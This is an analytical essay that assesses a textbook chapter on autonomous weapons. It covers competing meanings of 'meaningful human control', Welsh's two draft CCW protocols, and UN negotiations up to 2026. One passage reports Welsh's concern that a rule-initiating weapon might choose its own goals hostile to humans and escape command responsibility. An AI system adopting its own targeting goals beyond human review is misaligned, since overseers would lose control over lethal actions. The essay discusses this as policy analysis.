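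Most people in the dispute say they want meaningful human control over AWS, but they mean at least four different things by it, two of which appear in the chapter. In the passage on regulation, control means that an AWS can distinguish combatants from civilians, can calculate proportionality and complies with command responsibility. Only the last condition involves a human, so an extremely accurate weapon that nobody could stop would meet the other two.

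In the passage on dignity, the chapter reports a much more natural meaning of the phrase, under which a person has to approve the target during the fighting itself, as a human in the loop. Bartneck and his co-authors do not mention that they have used the phrase in two senses.

Campaigners want more than human approval of each launch. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, told CCW delegates that pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control in any substantive sense. A Patriot operator who confirms every launch without understanding what is on the screen would satisfy the chapter's second meaning but not theirs. According to Scientific American, Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control said that campaigners had been lobbying for a general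 requirement covering all weapons rather than a complete ban on one technical capability.

The most permissive meaning of human control comes from two Dutch advisory bodies, which, according to Welsh, wrote in 2015 of control "in the wider loop". A human in the wider loop approves the target classes and rules before activation, but not each attack. Harpy would meet this standard because people set its target class in advance.

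Welsh and the campaigners both think that a hurried person pressing a button has little real control. The campaigners conclude that the person needs more time and information, while Welsh sees a reason to doubt that the person should be involved.

The vocabulary is still a problem. *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026) describes a dozen years of efforts at regulation as "a series of widening circles" and promotes another phrase, "mindful human control".

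### Draft A and Draft B

In *Regulating Lethal and Harmful Autonomy*, Welsh (2019) turned two of these meanings into drafts of a new protocol to the CCW. Draft A requires a human in the loop and is his interpretation of what the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and similar groups want. Draft B requires only a human in the wider loop.

The first three articles are the same in both. They set out the scope, define the terms and require an AWS to keep timestamped logs, so that people can inspect the reasoning behind an attack. Most of Article 4 is common to both as well. It bans weapons that perform all three critical functions without people, and it bans any weapon that defines its own targets. A "Responsible Officer" must understand what the weapon will attack and be satisfied that it can comply with IHL. Before anyone switches it on, an officer must also take responsibility for its configuration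 and state of repair. (The ban on full autonomy adds nothing, since a fully autonomous weapon defines its own targets and the next paragraph bans it anyway.)

The drafts differ in the third paragraph of Article 4. Suppose an officer launches a drone to attack tanks in a valley, and it finds one twenty minutes later. Under Draft A, the drone must wait until an officer confirms the attack "with a positive act". Under Draft B, it may fire at once because the officer approved tanks as a target class before the launch. Draft B's third paragraph only repeats that an officer must take responsibility before activation.

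Draft A would otherwise ban weapons that many states already own, so its Article 5 exempts anti-tank and anti-ship mines, acoustic torpedoes and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It also exempts close-in defences that have to work too fast for human control, as long as an officer can watch and abort. (Article 4 cites Article 6 for these exceptions, but there is no Article 6, so Welsh presumably meant Article 5.) Draft B has no exemptions because it bans no existing weapons.

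Welsh included a table of weapons and how each draft would treat them. These are five of his nine cases:

| Weapon | What it does without a person | Role | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Selects and engages | Defensive | Permitted | Permitted |
| Phalanx | Selects and engages | Defensive | Permitted | Permitted |
| Harpy | Selects and engages | Offensive | Permitted | Permitted |
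| Kalashnikov autonomous tank | Selects and engages | Offensive | Banned | Permitted |
| Future system that sets its own target classes | Defines, selects and engages | Offensive | Banned | Banned |

The first four weapons perform the same two functions on their own, yet Draft A bans only the tank. It permits the mine because Article 5 exempts it by type, Phalanx because an officer can abort its attacks, and Harpy because it is an anti-radiation missile. No exemption covers the tank, so an officer would have to confirm every shot. Draft B permits all four because people define their targets.

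Draft A is supposed to represent the campaigners, so it is surprising that it exempts Harpy, probably the only weapon in the chapter's list that they would want to ban. Welsh says the exemptions cover weapons already widely fielded. That may help with the states that own them, but it makes Draft A milder than what the campaigners want.

A more recent case shows how much Draft B leaves to the officer's judgment. PJ Media's *What Happens When You Remove the Human from the AI Killbot Chain* (2026), drawing on a New Scientist report, describes a 2024 combat test in which Ukraine used ten attack drones that had no link to their operators. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck. Draft A would ban these drones because nobody could confirm an attack. Draft B would require the officer to be satisfied that they could comply with IHL, but one person quoted in the article said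 that "everything it sees will be killed". An officer might accept that in a trench line with no civilians, but hardly in a village. Ukraine has not repeated the test, and New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian government bans AI from the final stage of an attack.

Welsh thinks Draft B is more likely to win the consensus that the CCW needs. He does not say that he prefers it, and he calls both drafts tentative. Draft B allows a stealthy combat aircraft to choose its own targets under rules a human has approved. Welsh suspects that many people would "bitterly oppose" such an aircraft, but he adds that leading air powers may insist on having one. His argument in Quillette about speed fits Draft B much better than Draft A, so Draft B is probably closer to his own view.

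### Systems that set their own targets

Both drafts are based on a distinction between rule-following and rule-initiating systems, which Welsh considers more useful than the one between "automated" and "autonomous". A rule-following system, for which his example is Aegis, pursues goals that people have set, under targeting rules and limits that people have defined or approved. A rule-initiating system finds its own targeting rules, perhaps in training data, and might even choose its own goals.

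Welsh rejects as "clearly unacceptable" any system that can set its own targeting policy and carry it out without human review. He finds it hard to see how command responsibility could work, since the commander would not know what the weapon was going to attack. People might be unable to follow the system's reasoning, and it might adopt goals hostile to humans. Welsh asks what interest a state could have in building a machine that might decide the world would be better off without that state. He adds that such a system is arguably unlawful already.

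These are good reasons, but they make Draft B look rather easy to sign. If no state wants such a weapon and the law arguably forbids it, states would give up little by accepting a ban. The ban could still be worth having, because states are more likely to agree to give up a weapon before they have paid for it.

The line is also harder to draw than the table suggests. Welsh would allow a machine to write the targeting rules if a person then reviewed and approved them. Whether a weapon was acceptable would then depend on how carefully an officer read the rules, and a busy officer might sign hundreds of pages without really reviewing them. Welsh does require that people be able to understand the rules before activation, and he admits that this poses "deep challenges" for machine learning.

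Suppose the officer approves "tanks" as targets, and a neural network that has learned from photographs what a tank looks like also fires on combine harvesters. Under Welsh's definitions, a person still defined the target class, and the harvester is a mistake in selection. But in practice the network determined what counted as a tank, and the officer may have had no way of knowing what it would count.

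Welsh is hopeful that a learning system can invent tactics and still respect limits, because AlphaGo found superhuman moves in the board game Go without ever breaking the rules. But limits are easier to respect in Go than in war. AlphaGo's programmers could list every legal move exactly, so the program only had to choose among them, whereas nobody can write such a list for proportionality.

### Later statements by Welsh and Bartneck

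About a year after the sprint, Bartneck interviewed Welsh for a podcast (Bartneck, 2020, *The Good Robot*). They did not discuss AWS, and Bartneck gave no opinion on military robots. Welsh repeated his view that responsibility belongs to the people who make a robot, and he compared the robot to "a puppet on a string".

Speaking to Bartneck, Welsh was much less confident about machine judgement than he had been in Quillette, where he saw nothing impossible in the harder problems of proportionality. Laws have gaps, he said, and courts fill them by asking what a reasonable person would do. He thought it would be "extraordinarily difficult" to reproduce this in AI, and guessed that solving machine morality as a whole might take 40 or 50 years. His own program had passed about 70 test cases, but he had given it all the relevant facts. Proportionality depends heavily on what a reasonable commander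 would have done, often with half the facts missing. If Welsh's estimate was right, weapons that could judge proportionality for themselves were decades away, and until then the people approving the weapons' rules would have to judge it in advance.

He sounded more hopeful in Quillette's *Robot Ethics and Colonial Legacies with Sean Welsh* (2025). Asked which human values AI should follow, he said it should simply comply with the law of the country it is in. He took a chatbot's success in the bar exam as a sign that AI can understand the law, but he still thought computers were bad at the practical common sense people use effortlessly. The interview does not discuss weapons, and the 2019 drafts seem to be his last detailed proposal for regulating them.

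## How fairly and accurately the chapter weighs the two sides

Bartneck and his co-authors promised an objective account of the arguments. Welsh had already covered many of them in Quillette, where he openly defended "combat robots". The two texts overlap so much that it is easy to see what the textbook kept and left out.

### What the authors kept from Welsh's article, and what they dropped

The passages on dignity are the closest match between the textbook and Welsh's Quillette article. Both end with the same 28-word sentence about meaningful human control, and the lines before it differ only slightly. In Quillette, Welsh begins his rebuttal in the next sentence, but the textbook's list of arguments against AWS ends there. The textbook doesn't cite the article, so a student who wondered how a defender of AWS might respond would not know where to look.

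This cut helps the case for a ban, and so does a change of label. Welsh had filed dignity under "Intuitive Arguments", whereas the textbook introduces it as perhaps the most "philosophically interesting" argument against AWS. The textbook also omits his replies on arms races and a poll he cited, published in 2016 by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Americans in the poll became more supportive of AWS if other countries were developing them, and more willing to use them if they would protect US forces. The poll weakens any argument that relies on public revulsion, though it can't settle whether AWS are acceptable.

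Other omissions weaken the opponents' case. Welsh wrote that "the most substantial arguments about AWS come down to risk", and he ended his survey of objections with two risks that the chapter leaves out. One is that AWS could shift risk onto civilians, and the other is that hackers could take over AWS in the middle of a battle and turn them on their own side.

The omission of hacking is more surprising, because the book is partly about computers. Hackers can also attack remotely piloted drones, perhaps more easily, since those depend on a radio link. But if a thousand autonomous weapons run the same software, one flaw could affect all of them, and no crews would be there to notice. Welsh also granted that states could use AWS for untraceable attacks, though he added that such operations don't depend on AWS, citing Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

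The chapter leaves out some of the best arguments for and against a ban, although a partisan in the debate had already written down both. Because the omissions affect both sides, they look more like an effort to save space than a sign of bias.

The authors could have been more open about where they stood. Welsh's biography in the book lists Quillette among the places that had published him, but does not mention that he had opposed a ban or had just drafted treaty text. Textbook authors may have opinions, but readers could have judged the chapter better if they had known his.

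### Who gets the space and the last word

A chapter can favor one side by giving it more space or by presenting it last. The word counts below are approximate because a few sentences could belong to either side. They exclude a paragraph on general just war theory, which concerns when a war is justified and how armies may fight it.

| Part of the chapter | Who speaks first | Who speaks last | Words for AWS | Words against |
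|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Proponents | Opponents | 220 | 45 |
| Proportionality | Proponents | Opponents | 50 | 90 |
| Responsibility | Opponents | Opponents | 100 | 120 |
| Ethical arguments | Proponents | Opponents | 230 | 300 |

The chapter gives the two sides about the same space overall and always puts the opponents' case last. Only the part on distinction is unbalanced, with 220 words for proponents and two sentences for opponents. One of those two sentences reports that "it has been frequently claimed" that AWS cannot tell combatants from non-combatants, as if this were an old complaint. Even so, the proponents' case includes the admission that machines struggle to tell peaceful behaviour from fighting, which is a better objection than Sharkey's ice cream example.

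The part on proportionality opens with "Proponents, on the other hand", before anyone has stated an objection. Somebody presumably swapped the two paragraphs without fixing the opening. As a result, a student reads that "excessive" is a vague term before learning what must not be excessive. The mistake favours the opponents, if anyone, because the passage now ends with the authors' own remark that it is "difficult to imagine" how an AWS could do the calculation.

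The wording, however, slightly favours the case for AWS. The chapter tends to introduce opponents' points with "it has been claimed" or "some argue", but its last argument in favour ends by stating flatly that leaders "have an ethical obligation" to reduce their own casualties, even by developing AWS. The chapter also quotes the philosophers Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Jeroen van den Hoven, who call the phrase "killer robots" an "insidious rhetorical trick". It adds that campaigners favour the phrase but doesn't explain why. Welsh had been milder in Quillette, where he called the phrase useful for grabbing headlines.

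The further reading consists of books by Ronald Arkin, Peter Singer and Paul Scharre. Only Arkin advocates AWS. The textbook uses Singer's book as evidence against AWS. Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy, but he interviews campaigners in his book. Still, the list should have included someone who wants a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* is free online and would have been an obvious choice, but the chapter does not cite it.

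The conclusion is the most one-sided part. Bartneck and his co-authors say that AWS "are already regulated" and that nobody may lawfully use them for genocide. Both points are true, but campaigners accept them and ask whether the existing law is enough. The authors then state that commanders are responsible for what their AWS do, but they have not answered the objection they reported two pages earlier, that punishing such commanders might be unjust.

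However, the last discussion question is whether there should be new law. Bartneck and colleagues also write in the book's final chapter that states need to discuss AI in warfare and "perhaps" regulate it internationally, so they are unlikely to consider the matter closed.

### What the citations support

The chapter's sourcing is weaker than its balance. For the opponents' claim that AWS cannot calculate proportionality, the chapter cites a 2013 article by Megan Braun and Daniel Brunstetter about the CIA's targeted killings with drones. People flew those drones and chose the targets. The article's title also refers to *jus ad vim*, the ethics of using force short of war, where the standard of proportionality may differ from the one in IHL. The article may include useful remarks about autonomy, but a student looking for the argument against AWS would do better to start elsewhere.

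The proponents' case is no better supported. Their point that politicians rarely publish their proportionality calculations comes from Christian Enemark's 2013 book on armed drones. Including the figures from Iraq, the chapter relies in three places on work about remotely piloted aircraft to discuss weapons that select their own targets.

The chapter says "experts generally agree" that AWS will bring a clear military advantage, but it cites only a 2001 essay by Thomas Adams. One essay can't establish what experts generally agree on, especially 18 years later. Welsh had quoted the same essay in Quillette and called it prescient, but he also included Adams's view that robotic weapons were "taking us to a place where we may not want to go". The textbook leaves out this reluctance. Oddly, it also puts the claim of military advantage among the arguments against AWS, where it helps to explain why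 countries might enter an arms race.

For the dignity argument, the chapter cites Christof Heyns's 2016 essay on living and dying with dignity, which is the right source, and a 2012 paper that Wagner wrote with Arkin and Patrick Ulam. The 2012 paper is mostly about engineering. Its abstract describes an "ethical governor" that restricts what a robot may do, a system that adjusts a robot's behaviour using something like guilt, and models of trust and deception. Dignity comes last, as something to maintain in relationships between humans and robots, and the abstract mentions care of the elderly among the settings that need ethical robots. This is a different subject from a right not to be killed by a machine, so the citation gives the claim little support. The chapter is also using a paper co-written by Arkin, a prominent defender of AWS, to support an argument for banning them.

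The short passage on regulation, where accuracy matters most, has no citations.

### Whether the law requires meaningful human control

The authors write there that "these regulating bodies require meaningful human control over the AWS". This was wrong when they wrote it and still is. The only body they have named, the CCW, is a treaty, and its expert group could discuss and recommend but not regulate.

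States had agreed on a list of guiding principles. The expert group settled ten in 2018, before the sprint, and added one in 2019. The CCW's member states endorsed all eleven that November, nine months before the book came out. Under the principles, IHL applies fully to AWS, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should check whether new weapons are lawful, and should consider the risks of hacking and of terrorists acquiring them. Under the eleventh principle, interaction between humans and machines should ensure compliance with the law. The principles are not binding and do not include the phrase "meaningful human control".

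Under another principle, states should not treat these weapons as if they were human. The textbook comes close to doing so when it explains human control as things the weapon must do, such as calculating proportionality. IHL puts its duties on people and states. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026, made this point when he summarised the case for new rules. He said some states see a gap in accountability because the law places obligations "on states and individuals, not on machines" (ThePrint, March 2026).

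Phalanx cannot calculate proportionality, but navies have used it lawfully for decades because officers decide when to switch it on. Under the textbook's conditions, it would be illegal. The conditions also require the machine to comply with command responsibility, which it cannot do because that principle applies to commanders. Taken literally, the passage makes AWS look less lawful than they are, which would be an odd mistake if the textbook were biased in their favour.

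By 2025 the negotiators were using another phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes delegations debating what it meant. The text they adopted in September 2026 refers to "control and human judgment", which In den Bosch presented as a requirement. But shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated its understanding that these words set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control. Even Russia calls human control important for complying with the law, although it wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Governments broadly agree that people must keep some control, but disagree about how much and whether the law already requires it.

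### The negotiations up to November 2026

According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the CCW's members asked the expert group in 2023 for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" could be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so states could work on the contents without first settling the most divisive issue. The group met for 30 days over three years. In a transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch says the group agreed on a description of lethal AWS, the requirement of human control, measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility.

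The December 2025 *Rolling Text* shows how such rules might look. States would not make or acquire AWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, except the few they need for training and developing countermeasures. Since IHL already forbids unlawful attacks, the main addition is that states would give up such weapons before anyone had used them.

Days before the final text was adopted, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft's mixture of prohibitions and regulations as "a valuable framework". The ICRC (2026) wanted any treaty to go further by prohibiting AWS that target people directly and restricting other AWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, rather than a house that soldiers happen to be using. This would avoid much of the difficulty over distinction, because the weapon would never have to determine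 whether a person was a fighter. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that the final text was "quite below our expectations".

A group may also agree on wording while disagreeing about what it covers. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari calls the group's description of AWS a "mixed success". Earlier drafts counted a component as part of the weapon only if the two were "functionally integrated". That excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The final text covers weapons and components "operating together", which Sari thinks could include a much looser network of sensors and software. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

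The Review Conference in November had to decide what to do with this text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on rules for AWS. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban on weapons that kill without a final human order. Early on 21 November, the conference instead agreed to keep working on the matter until 2028.

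Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while Ziegler's post names the United States among the opponents of a binding mandate. Both can be right, since either country could have blocked the mandate alone under the consensus rule. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to start drafting. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to ABC News, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the glass could be half full or half empty.

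Countries that want a treaty could try elsewhere. No single state can block a decision in the UN General Assembly, which passed resolutions on AWS by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and by 166 to 3 a year later. These resolutions are not binding, but the votes show how isolated the objectors are. States have also left the consensus forum before, to write the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia, China and the United States joined neither, and a treaty on AWS without them would leave out some of the countries most likely to build the weapons. Russia said in September that discussing AWS in other forums would be "counterproductive". The textbook describes the CCW as generally considered the appropriate forum. That was fair in 2019, but a student today should also learn that the consensus rule is a large part of why there is still no treaty.

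American policy does not ban AWS or require a human in the loop. The Pentagon's 2023 directive calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Depending on the weapon, that could mean approving each shot or only setting the rules beforehand, so the policy is closer to Welsh's Draft B than to his Draft A. Senior officials must approve most new AWS before development and again before deployment. Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, and the Pentagon can waive it in an emergency. Bartneck and his co-authors do not mention the directive, although its first version dates from 2012. Austria's delegate warned in September that relying on "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law.
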